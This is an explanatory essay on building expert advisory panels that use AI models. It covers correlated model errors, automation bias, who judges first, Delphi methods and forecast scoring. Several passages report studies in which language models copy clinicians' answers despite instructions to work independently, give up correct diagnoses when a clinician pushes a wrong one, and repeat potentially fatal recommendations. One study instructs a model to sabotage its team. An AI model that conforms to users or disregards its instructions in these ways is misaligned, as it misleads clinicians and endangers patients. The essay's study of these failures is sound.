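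In more than 95% of the systems they reviewed, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. The averages therefore depend on how well people handled advice as well as on how much their errors overlapped with the AI's. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers. When participants had both this feedback and explanations of the AI's advice, the combination tended to beat the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.30. With explanations but no feedback, it did worse by 0.31. No study had varied the feedback itself, so something else may account for the difference. A drug panel, which may wait years to learn whether its advice was right, resembles the studies without feedback.

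### Whether five models are five opinions

Adding several more models to a panel that already has a useful one can add little. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when several of the 15 models tested got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often did not select it.

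Buying models from different developers reduces the risk of duplication but doesn't remove it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared a model from Google with one from the company Writer and found no publicly stated connection between them. When both models got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 99.87% of the time. More accurate models also tended to agree more in their errors, so a panel that picks the top five from a league table may end up with models that make many of the same mistakes. A similar problem may arise between models and people, since Jeddi and colleagues found in 2026 that more accurate models' forecasts also track those of human crowds more closely.

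Careful selection can still find models that complement one another. Aitchison and colleagues, who work for a forecasting company, looked for the best way to divide five forecasts per question among five models. They tried all 101 permitted combinations on 113 yes/no questions, and the best one used four of the models. Removing Grok 4 from it lowered the score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where constant answers of 50% score 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but its forecasts differed more from the others'. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were so alike that removing either one lowered the score by less than 0.1 point. Because the researchers chose the best combination and scored it on the same questions, these figures probably make it look better than it is.

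Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, asked whether two weaker forecasters could replace a stronger one. They sorted 70 forecasters, each a combination of model, prompt and information, into 16 groups. In 11 of the groups, at least one pair of weaker forecasters matched or beat the strongest member when their forecasts were combined using weights fitted on separate questions. But each group had about 70 pairs, and it is much easier to find a successful pair afterwards than to pick it in advance. Adding more models did not consistently improve the results.

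Letting the models talk to one another brings small gains at best. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) had groups of three models forecast 202 questions, read one another's forecasts and reasons, and then revise. They scored the groups by log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes most heavily. When GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5 worked together with the same information, discussion cut the penalty from 0.501 to 0.481 (about 4%). When all three were copies of one model, discussion did not help, and the penalty rose slightly. The gain for mixed groups is tentative because its p-value of 0.017 meets the usual 0.05 threshold but not the 0.0125 that a strict correction for the study's four comparisons would require.

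Discussion can also lead a team away from its best member's answer. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four models discuss a problem for four rounds and then vote. Across five sets of difficult questions, teams scored between 6.3% and 41.1% below their best member. Telling a team which member was the expert helped only modestly. Transcripts showed the models settling on positions between the expert's view and everyone else's, and the problem got worse in larger teams. This tendency to compromise also meant that a member instructed to sabotage the team did little damage.

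Human teams, by contrast, usually perform as well as their expert once they know who the expert is, according to older research that Pappu and colleagues cite. Nine cardiologists might therefore defer to the liver specialist on a question about livers, whereas nine models might settle midway between her estimate and their own. A panel that consults several models should collect their answers separately and compare them, because the models may discard the right answer in reaching agreement.

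### Personas and separately trained models

An easier way to create apparent variety is to give one model several personas, which are instructions to answer as, say, a cautious liver specialist or an optimistic cardiologist. A persona affects which considerations the model raises, how it weighs them and how it writes, but it does not change the parameters, the numbers that hold what the model learned in training. If the training data had nothing about a rare liver reaction, neither persona will supply that information, and if the data contained an error, both may repeat it. Pappu and colleagues therefore chose different models for their difficult questions.

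Further training changes a model's parameters and can make the model more distinctive. In the best combination Aitchison and colleagues found, two of the five forecasts came from an open model they had trained further on forecasting questions.

Personas can disagree. In *ReviewerToo* (2025), a study of AI reviewers for scientific papers, some personas, such as the permissive and the critical ones, diverged strongly from others. Much of that disagreement probably comes from their instructions, which set how good a paper has to be. If ten personas voted on a heart drug, the tally would similarly depend on how many cautious and how many lenient personas someone had written. It would largely reflect that person's value choice, even though it would look like a spread of expert opinion.

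AI personas are more useful for widening the range of ideas before anyone votes. *Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect in human-AI collaborative ideation* (2026) followed up an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, in which AI plot ideas made people's stories more creative but also more alike. The new study used ten personas to generate 300 plots and had people write stories with or without seeing them. Stories by people who saw the plots were as varied as those by people who worked alone, and there was some evidence that seeing a single plot made stories more varied. A drug panel could use personas in the same way to list possible harms or questions for the manufacturer. Its experts would then have to check which items had any evidence behind them.

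### When everyone consults the same assistant

Panel members' ideas can become more alike even if the model has no seat on the panel, because each member may consult it in private. Knowledge at Wharton, the magazine of the University of Pennsylvania's business school, describes a reanalysis by Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch of earlier brainstorming experiments. In one task, people had to invent a toy that used a fan and a brick. Only 6% of the ideas from people who used ChatGPT were unique, compared with all of the ideas from the group that worked without AI. Several ChatGPT users independently chose the name "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Across all the experiments, ChatGPT users' ideas were significantly less varied in 37 of 45 comparisons, even though the individual ideas were often better.

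Some of the similarity arose because users tended to type similar prompts. The researchers recommend varying the prompts, using several models and having people write down their own ideas first. Experts know far more about their subject than the participants knew about toys, so they should depend less on the first suggestion. But ten members who all ask for "the main safety concerns" in the same file are giving the model much the same prompt.

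Peer review, in which scientists judge papers before publication, is closer to the work of an advisory panel. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) examined all 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, and reported that 21% were AI-generated. It also found that AI reviewers varied less in perspective than human reviewers. The senior members who make the final decisions rely on differences between reviews to see where a paper is contentious.

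*Homogenization or Epistemic Pluralism* used data from a major computer science conference to simulate review panels with different proportions of human and AI reviewers. The AI reviews were more positive and more alike, and as their share grew, the panels became more favourable. They also accepted more applied work and less foundational and critical work. A research funder that added AI reviewers to save time could shift its priorities in the same way without its board discussing the change.

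Such a tilt may vary in direction between models and kinds of work. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared three models with human reviewers on 300 ICLR papers and found that the models used a narrower part of the rating scale. The OpenAI and Claude models gave comparatively low ratings to the papers that the conference selected for talks, its most prominent slots. The models also complained more often than human reviewers about missing comparisons with existing methods, and less often about computing costs. A panel that averages such ratings could have trouble separating an outstanding proposal from a sound one.

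Sharing an AI assistant does not always make people's mistakes more alike. In an experiment on cancer diagnosis, *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) measured how much participants' errors overlapped. The score was 47.1 for people who never had AI and 25.7 for those who had it during the task. Simulated committees of the assisted participants also gained more from majority voting. A plausible explanation is that the same difficult cases misled most of the unassisted people, and the AI corrected those shared errors, leaving mainly individual ones. The AI was a predictive tool for one well-defined task, and part of the drop may reflect fewer errors overall. Still, a convenor has to test whether an assistant makes a particular panel more uniform, rather than assume it will.

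### Selecting for different mistakes

The test uses past cases from outside the models' training data. Each candidate, human or AI, judges the cases alone, and the convenor calculates how strongly each pair's errors correlate. Forty cases can be enough to identify two candidates who make nearly the same errors, since a measured correlation of 0.9 implies a true value between about 0.82 and 0.95. They are too few to rank candidates who differ only moderately. The convenor should choose on one set of cases and confirm the choice on another, because the best performer on one set has usually had some luck. The convenor should also repeat the test for each new version of a model.

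The next step is to keep some members unassisted. Suppose ten experts' errors have a correlation of 0.2 when they work alone and 0.6 when they share an assistant. By the formula for the effective number of opinions, the panel is equivalent to 3.6 independent judges if nobody uses the assistant and 1.6 if everybody does. If five members use it, and their errors still correlate at only 0.2 with those of the other five, the panel is equivalent to 2.8. The assistant may still be worthwhile if it makes each expert much more accurate. With these made-up figures, it would have to cut the variance of each expert's errors by more than 56% for the fully assisted panel to do better than the unassisted one.

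Drawing lots would be the fairest way to decide who works without AI, but on a panel of ten it could leave every liver expert with the same AI summary. It is safer to have at least one person per main subject read the original documents. That person should also avoid colleagues' AI summaries, or errors in the summaries may reach everyone anyway. Members who work without AI can still have learned from it beforehand. In *Tool and Trainer?*, people who trained with AI and then worked without it found 74.7% of the positive cases, compared with 70.6% for those who had AI only during the task.

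Finally, the convenor should recruit people who bring different evidence and methods. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, give a simple model of why this helps. Let p be the weight that each judge's error gives to evidence everyone has seen, and 1 − p the weight it gives to evidence only that judge has seen. If the errors from the two sources are equally large and unrelated, and the private errors are unrelated between judges, the error correlation between any two judges is

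r = p² / [p² + (1 − p)²]

When shared evidence has a weight of 0.8, the correlation is 0.94, and at a weight of 0.5 it falls to 0.5. Ten specialists who read the same briefing pack may provide little more than one independent opinion, even if they come from different hospitals.

Li and colleagues tested the idea with three copies of a model on 375 forecasting questions. The average squared error was 0.193 when all three copies had every document and 0.178 when they shared the most relevant half and divided up the rest. With that split, discussion removed 73% of the variance between their forecasts, compared with 90–92% when they had the same documents or a random split. The error rose to 0.191 when the copies shared only 30% of the documents. Private evidence also has to be informative. Schneider and Schramm gave their models different pieces of background and saw no clear extra benefit,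 probably because the background itself hadn't improved the forecasts.

On the drug panel, everyone could read the main trial report. One member might also know the unpublished case reports from transplant centres, another could reanalyse the raw enzyme readings, and a third could estimate the risk from the record of similar drugs. The members would have to explain their reasoning to one another, because the AI agents in Li and colleagues' experiment had their highest error, 0.211, when they exchanged forecasts without reasons.

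## Deciding who judges first, the expert or the model

Once a convenor has chosen the experts and the model, someone has to decide who sees whose answer, and when. If the model advises before the expert has written anything down, the expert's own view goes unrecorded. When the expert answers first, that answer can distort the model's comments. Much of the reasoning about order comes from older experiments on groups of people without AI.

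### Estimates that drift together

Seeing other people's answers can make a group more uniform without making it more accurate. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues showed this in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011) with 144 students in Zurich. In groups of 12, the students answered six questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had in 2006. Each student sat alone in a cubicle and answered every question five times. Between rounds, they saw no other estimates for two of the questions, the group's average for another two, and everyone's estimates for the last two. They earned money only for accurate answers.

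When students could see other estimates, the spread of their own estimates shrank sharply, but the group's collective error barely changed. By the variance identity, the average student must therefore have moved closer to the truth. The true value also ended up nearer the edge of the range of estimates, which would mislead a minister who used that range to judge how uncertain the experts were. The students also became more confident.

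The case against feedback is weakened by a few enormous guesses, which inflated the averages that students saw. For the population density of Switzerland, which is 184 people per square kilometre, the first estimates averaged 2,644, while their geometric mean (an average taken on a logarithmic scale, which dampens extreme values) was 132. Some students were therefore moving their estimates towards a misleading average. First estimates tended to be closer together when students knew that others would see them, which matters for anyone who collects first judgments. Lorenz and colleagues suspect that people gave safer answers to avoid standing out.

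Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, gave a more favourable account of influence. They randomly assigned people to a decentralized network, in which everyone was connected to the same number of others; a centralized network, in which a few people had far more influence than the rest; or a control group, whose members revised their estimates without seeing anyone else's. They found that influence in decentralized networks reliably improved the group's average estimate.

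Whether the group's average improves depends on who revises their estimate. If everybody moves the same fraction of the way towards the average, the average doesn't change. But people who are further from the truth tend to revise more, which can bring the average closer to it. Suppose the true value is 100 and three members estimate 100, 110 and 180, for an average of 130. If the third moves halfway to the average, to 155, and the other two don't change their estimates, the new average is about 122. In a centralized network, where a few people have most of the influence, the result depends instead on whether those people happen to be right (Becker, 2018).

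An AI model that all the members consult has the most central position possible. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, describe a group with one especially influential member by the formula

group's estimate = ω × influential member's estimate + (1 − ω) × average of all first estimates

Here ω runs from 0, where everyone counts equally, to 1, where one person decides everything. The same calculation works for a shared model. ω was 0.5 in the earlier example, where five experts each moved halfway to the model's estimate. A single human panel member is unlikely to have that much influence over all the others.

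Almaatouq and colleagues reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the effect of centralized influence depended on how the first estimates were distributed. More centralized influence tended to reduce the group's error when the estimates had a long tail of very high guesses, because it diluted those guesses, but tended to increase the error when the estimates were spread more evenly. A shared model might therefore help a panel that is estimating cases of liver failure per million patients, where one member can easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. It is less useful when every answer is a probability between 0 and 1. A panel can tell which case applies only if it has collected the first estimates privately.

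### The Delphi method

Panels had a procedure for this long before language models. In a Delphi study, a coordinator sends every expert the same questions, and the experts answer privately, giving their reasons. The coordinator returns an anonymous summary, typically the middle value, the range, and the arguments for the high and low answers. Each expert then revises or keeps their original answer, and those who remain far from the middle explain why. After a fixed number of rounds, or once the answers stop changing, the coordinator takes the mean or median of the last set.

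*The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) lists the Delphi method's four components as anonymity, iteration, controlled feedback and statistical aggregation. It also cites Rowe, Wright and McColl, who found that estimates were more accurate with feedback, whether statistics or arguments, than without it. This seems to contradict the Zurich results, but the Zurich students who saw only an average were in effect doing a Delphi study without the reasons. A student who learns only that the others' average is 2,644 can't tell whether the others know something or have misjudged the scale.

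Anonymity protects junior members from senior ones, but it doesn't hide how many members hold each view. If the summary shows nine answers near "approve" and one near "wait", the liver specialist who answered "wait" knows she is alone. A coordinator can reduce this pressure by circulating the arguments before the tally. The coordinator can also stop when answers are stable instead of waiting for agreement, so that a lasting disagreement can stand.

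### What wrong advice does to trained physicians

The Zurich students were guessing about things they hardly knew, whereas Qazi and colleagues tested professionals with relevant training in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians, recruited from several medical institutions in Pakistan in 2025, had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and for each case they could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual medical resources. A randomly chosen half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

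Three physicians scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group an answer came from. The group given error-free advice scored 84.9%, and the group given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points, with a 95% range from 8.3 to 19.7. On the most likely diagnosis, the adjusted difference was 18.3 points.

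These averages probably understate the harm from an individual error. Half of the cases in the second group had sound advice, so if the errors affected only the flawed cases, the loss on those was about 28 points. Also, only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a service that summarises medical research for doctors.

The result is consistent with earlier research on automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation and later found in medicine. *Black Box Warning*, a review of language models in the treatment of infectious diseases, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a machine's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In another study it cites, wrong alerts from prescribing software increased the overall number of prescribing errors. The mammography experiment by Dratsch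 and colleagues found large losses even among very experienced readers. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that moderately experienced readers in that experiment gave correct ratings 81.3% of the time when the suggestions were correct and 24.8% of the time when they were wrong, which was little better than the beginners' result.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial by Qazi and colleagues shows the effect of wrong information, not of automation as such. A doctor might do just as badly after reading the same errors in a colleague's notes. The trial's public registration, *Trust or Verify* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), lists two planned groups, both with ChatGPT. Nobody received the same errors from a human source, so the trial can't settle this.

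To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would show the same recommendations, some correct and some flawed, to four randomly chosen groups. Two groups would believe that the advice came from an AI model and two that it came from an experienced colleague. The effect of automation as such is then

(score with correct AI advice − score with flawed AI advice) − (score with correct colleague's advice − score with flawed colleague's advice)

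If the errors lowered scores by 14 points under the AI label and 11 under the colleague's name, only three points would be due to automation. The other 11 would be the ordinary effect of bad information. The experimenter should also record whether participants opened other sources, to see who had checked the advice.

The objection matters more for psychology than for the order of work on a panel, because people can't follow a wrong recommendation before they see it, whatever their reasons for following one.

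Warnings help somewhat. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the follow-up with 72 physicians, one group saw a note on ChatGPT's accuracy in standard tests, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The ratings came from three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations, but the 95% range was 1.4 to 13.9, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Models from different developers often make the same mistakes, so the light may be green for a wrong recommendation.

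### A trial that varied the order

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders directly. They gave 70 US physicians, 39 of them still in specialist training, an hour to work through up to six unpublished cases based on real patients. The AI was a version of GPT-4 with custom instructions.

In the AI-first group, physicians pasted the case into the system and saw its diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. In the AI-second group, they answered first, using search engines and medical reference works, and then pasted in the case and their answers. The system was supposed to analyse the case independently, then produce a table of agreements and disagreements with a critique of each diagnosis. Physicians then kept or revised their answers. Their first answers served as the baseline for work without AI.

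| Condition | Average score | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% | First answers of the AI-second group, 146 cases |
| AI second | 82% | 43 physicians, 146 cases |
| AI first | 85% | 27 physicians, 108 cases |
| AI alone | 87% | 30 of the model's own answers |

Clinicians did clearly better with either order than with conventional resources. The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was designed to detect a difference of about 10 points. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which determine what happens to a patient. This was one of several secondary comparisons, and Everett and colleagues describe the whole trial as exploratory.

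A simple explanation for the advantage is that the model was better at these cases than the physicians, so those who relied on it earlier did better. That would be a good reason to put the model first if panel work resembled these written cases. But the cases included all the relevant information, such as the history, examination and test results, which a drug panel rarely has.

The AI-second group has a different advantage: physicians recorded their answers before consulting the AI, so the researchers could measure what changed afterward. Scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, where a physician had replaced a better answer with a worse one. All but one of the losses were a single point out of four. The AI-first group scored better but had no record of earlier answers, so the researchers could not count how often dissent was lost.

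The physicians' own impressions would not have revealed the problem, since at least 96% of each group agreed that the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their diagnoses.

### The model anchors on the expert

In the AI-second group, the model had instructions to complete its own analysis before considering the physician's answers, but the researcher who ran the sessions noticed that it often didn't seem to. Everett and colleagues therefore sampled 29 encounters from each group, covering the same two cases, and checked how often all three of a physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the model's supposedly independent list of five.

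The model's diagnoses overlapped completely with the physician's in 48% of encounters when it had read the physician's answers, and in 3%, or one in 29, when it had seen only the case. For recommended next steps, complete overlap was 52% when it had read the answers and 24% when it had not. AI-first physicians had no earlier answers to compare, so the researchers used the AI-second group's answers for both conditions. The sample was small, the researchers did the analysis after seeing the transcripts, and another language model decided which diagnoses matched. Still, the same model was working on the same cases, and the gap in diagnoses is very large.

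This probably happens because a language model generates each word from all the text in its context, including any part it was told to ignore. A physician in this arrangement may read the model's list as a second opinion when it partly repeats her own. She learns much less from full agreement if it occurs half of the time after the model has seen her answer than if it occurs once in 29 blind comparisons.

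Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, repeated the test on a larger scale. They used 61 difficult cases published by the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 configurations of eight models, with 20 runs per case and condition. The models saw each case alone, with an expert's reasoning, or with reasoning that lacked the correct diagnosis and recommended poor next steps. The researchers again told the models to do their own analysis and not to mimic the clinician.

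When given the expert's reasoning, every configuration listed the correct diagnosis more often, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Some of this gain was copying, since the expert's list contained the answer. When given the flawed reasoning, models listed the correct diagnosis 5.4 points less often on average. The loss was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. Of the suggested steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, GPT-4o also repeated 77.8% at least once in its 20 runs, compared with 11.1% for the safer of the two Gemini 3 Pro settings.

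Debating with the model is an unreliable way to find out who is right. When a clinician argued for a plausible but wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o abandoned a correct one 97% of the time. GPT-5 with extended reasoning rarely did so, but when it was wrong and the clinician was right, it accepted the correction only about a quarter of the time. Lopez and colleagues call the first type of model conformist and the second dogmatic. A clinician can learn little about the evidence from a conformist model's agreement or a dogmatic model's resistance.

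Telling the model that an expert is unsure gives some protection against the expert's mistakes. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points after reading a clinician's flawed reasoning, but the loss disappeared when the input began with a statement that the clinician wasn't confident in it. The effect on the most dangerous recommendations was less reliable. A panel that has to show experts' views to the model should at least add such a statement, but withholding the views is much safer.

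The experts should therefore judge without seeing the model's output, and the model should run in a separate session without seeing the experts' answers. A new chat window may not be enough, because some systems carry over memories from earlier conversations or search shared folders, which could contain a member's notes or the chair's draft conclusion. The person who writes the prompt should not have read the experts' answers either, because a question like "Is six months long enough to rule out liver damage?" can reveal an expert's concern to the model.

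### What independence costs

Experts who commit themselves first may make too little use of good advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as recognising skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When the AI disagreed with people's own judgment, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right and rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong. They were too reluctant to change their minds, although this also protected them from most of the bad advice.

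Their alternative has one person and the AI each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, the decision stands, and if they don't, a second person who hasn't seen any AI output breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this by pairing recorded decisions, and this method beat AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points on average.

Their formulas show where the gain comes from. Let h be the probability that a person is right and m the probability that the model is. If all judgments are independent, the accuracy of the tie-break procedure is

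hm + h(1 − m)h + (1 − h)mh

The first term covers cases where the first person and the model are both right. In the other two, only one of them is right and the second person has to side with that one. If the person instead receives the model's advice, accuracy is

hm + h(1 − m)(1 − f) + (1 − h)mc

where c is the share of correct advice that a mistaken person adopts and f is the share of wrong advice that a correct person adopts. With h at 0.7, m at 0.8, and the observed rates of 0.34 for c and 0.20 for f, the tie-break is right 82.6% of the time and the advised person 75.4%.

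Real tie-breakers fall slightly short of the first figure because cases that mislead a model often mislead people too. In the ten datasets, second judges sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right, but rejected its answer only 47% of the time when it was wrong. At those rates, the tie-break's accuracy in the example drops to 79.6%, which is still better than advice. The tie-break did 10.4 points better than advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points worse when it was wrong. If those gaps held elsewhere, the tie-break would be the better choice whenever the model was right more than about 53% of the time.

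The procedure also takes extra labour, since between 22% and 49% of cases needed a second judge. It suits a single yes-or-no decision better than an advisory panel. If a cardiologist and the model both said "approve", the case would be closed before the liver specialist had spoken. A panel can keep the expert and model judgments separate, and perhaps use a fresh second judge, without closing the case when two answers match. It would still need to decide how to combine the final judgments.

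To measure dissent, a panel needs each expert's judgment before and after seeing the model's view. Collecting both also eases this trade-off, because the expert can use whatever the model got right when making the second judgment. But experts may still hold too closely to their first judgment. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026), which proposes this order for accountants, leaves open whether an early estimate reduces harmful reliance on the model or entrenches a human mistake. The 34% figure suggests that entrenchment is a danger, so the second judgment needs as much care as the first.

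### A sealed sequence

The following sequence needs no special software beyond a shared form and a secretary who can keep a secret.

1. Each member sends the secretary a sealed judgment before using any AI tool on the question. It contains an answer, the main evidence behind it, a confidence level from 0 to 100%, and a sentence on what would change the member's mind. The secretary promises that colleagues will see the reasons without names, which should make members less inclined to play safe.

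2. Someone who hasn't read these judgments gives the model the same question and the same file in a fresh session. This person runs it several times and seals every output, together with the prompt and the model's version, so that nobody can later pick the most convenient run.

3. The secretary opens both sets and lists where they agree, where they differ, and which evidence appears on only one side. Members receive the arguments first and the numbers afterwards.

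4. Each member privately keeps or revises the answer and names the evidence that decided it. The revised judgment goes next to the sealed one and never replaces it.

Running the model several times is worthwhile because it can answer the same question differently each time. When Lopez and colleagues kept only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of 20 runs, the share of potentially fatal suggestions that got through fell from 32.1% to 5.3%. But the filter also removed about a fifth of the helpful ones. A panel looks for neglected risks as well as safe recommendations, so the secretary should keep rare points and label them as rare.

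The comparison is the weakest stage because it first brings together the experts' answers and the model's. A model that writes the comparison reads the experts' answers and may skew its account of the dispute towards them. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the system also left out the joint analysis it was meant to produce in 10% of AI-second cases. The secretary should therefore check any AI-written comparison against the sealed originals, and members should be able to read those originals with the names removed.

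Members need time to revise their estimates. In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, experts moved towards the AI's figure whether the change would make their estimates better or worse, and this effect was stronger under time pressure. The panel will learn little from changes that members make in the last ten minutes before lunch. If a member's reason for revising is "the model disagreed", the secretary should also ask what the model had found. The disagreement may be a good reason if the model has a strong record on similar questions, but then the member should cite that record.

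On the drug panel, the liver specialist seals an estimate that one patient in a thousand will suffer severe liver injury. The model, in its own session, estimates one in ten thousand and cites four trials of related drugs. The secretary's list shows the tenfold gap and the specialist's note that only twelve-month data would change her mind. The note prompts someone to check how long the four trials ran, and none lasted more than six months. The specialist keeps her estimate. Two colleagues who had sealed much lower figures raise theirs and give the length of the trials as the reason. If one of the trials had followed patients for two years and the specialist had lowered her estimate, the same record would have shown why.

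An urgent meeting may not leave time for all four steps. The experts' sealed judgment is the one to keep, because an expert who has read the model's answer can no longer judge without knowing it. A secretary can run the model again the next day in a clean session.

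## Weighing and combining human and model forecasts

At the end of the sealed sequence, the secretary holds forecasts from the experts and from the model, and the regulator may want a single number. How much each forecast should count depends on which source has been more accurate and on whether the sources make the same mistakes. Forecasting is a good field for studying both, because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened.

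### Scoring a probability

The usual measure for yes/no questions is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between a forecaster's probabilities and the outcomes, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

An expert who puts the chance of a liver warning at 80% scores 0.04 if the warning comes and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

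The score rewards honesty. If an expert believes that the probability is q but states f, her expected score is

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = q(1 − q) + (f − q)²

No choice of f can reduce the first term on the right, which is luck. The second is zero only if she states what she believes. A specialist who believes 30% but says 60% to alarm the regulator adds 0.09 to her expected score. Statisticians call such a score proper. Proper scores reward both calibration and sharpness, as Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*. Events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 30% happen about 30% of the time, and a sharp forecaster's probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

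Because of the luck term, scores on different sets of questions are not comparable. Even a forecaster who knows the true probabilities expects a score of 0.25 on a coin toss, but only about 0.02 on an event with a 2% chance. A panel therefore has to score its experts and its model on the same questions.

### Where the models stand

On standard questions, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, who are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark, takes half its questions from data series such as share prices and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The leading system, from Cassi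 AI, was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions.

The superforecasters in this comparison answered only once, in July 2024, and the institute warns that its statistical extrapolation from their answers grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that they worked largely alone and updated little, although discussion and updating are essential to how they normally forecast. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result of the comparison.

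*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) raises a more important problem for a panel. On each market question, ForecastBench shows participants, including the superforecasters, the market's price, which is in effect a crowd's forecast. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than that price, and none did better after a correction for the number of tests. The benchmark's own baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. A model can therefore look accurate by repeating the crowd's forecast, and a panel that can see the same price would learn nothing from such a model.

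In a spring 2026 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 1.25 points per question, on a scale where 0 means equal performance. Metaculus gives a 95% range of −4.87 to 2.37 for the bots' score over 99 questions, so the professionals' lead could be luck. A year earlier, they led by 20 points. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts, so the bots couldn't copy them.

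The summer results, published on 1 December 2026, were closer still. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts the professionals ahead by 0.26 points, far from a statistically significant lead. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in a separate contest, the Metaculus Cup, in late August. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

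These contests mostly ask whether something will happen by a certain date. Panels more often need conditional forecasts, such as how many patients would suffer liver failure if the regulator approved the drug now, and how many if it waited. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists such questions among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters. They are also harder to score, because nobody observes what would have happened under the option the regulator didn't choose. On the kind of question the contests ask, a panel of specialists without forecasting records should be prepared for the model's forecasts to be more accurate than its own.

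### People forecasting with an assistant

Even a bad assistant can improve individual forecasts. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) tested 991 people recruited online. In November 2023, participants forecast six end-of-year outcomes, such as the closing value of a US share index and the number of refugees and migrants who would reach Europe by sea in December. One group could chat with a version of GPT-4-Turbo instructed to follow superforecasters' habits. Another could chat with a version instructed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates, meaning how often similar events have happened. A control group had an older, weaker chatbot instructed not to forecast.

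All the answers were numbers, so instead of using Brier scores, the researchers measured how far each answer was from the truth, on a common scale across questions. Average errors were 24% lower with the good assistant than in the control group and 28% lower with the poor one, and the two assistants did not differ significantly.

This is surprising because the poor assistant, when the researchers asked it directly, overestimated sea arrivals by 471%, compared with 20% for the good one. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model may help by making people think. But the control group's chatbot refused to forecast, so the experiment doesn't show whether either assistant was better than no AI.

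One question, about the bitcoin network's computing rate, distorted the comparison. Some participants may have given the price of a bitcoin instead, which is many orders of magnitude smaller, and the poor assistant's inflated figures happened to help there. Without that question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the poor one by 29%.

Schoenegger and colleagues also worried that a shared assistant would make forecasts too similar and the crowd's combined forecast less accurate. They tested this by measuring the accuracy of each group's median forecast, but did not directly measure how much the forecasts varied.

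| Error (lower is better) | Weak chatbot | Good assistant | Poor assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person, all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Average person, without bitcoin | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Group median, all six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
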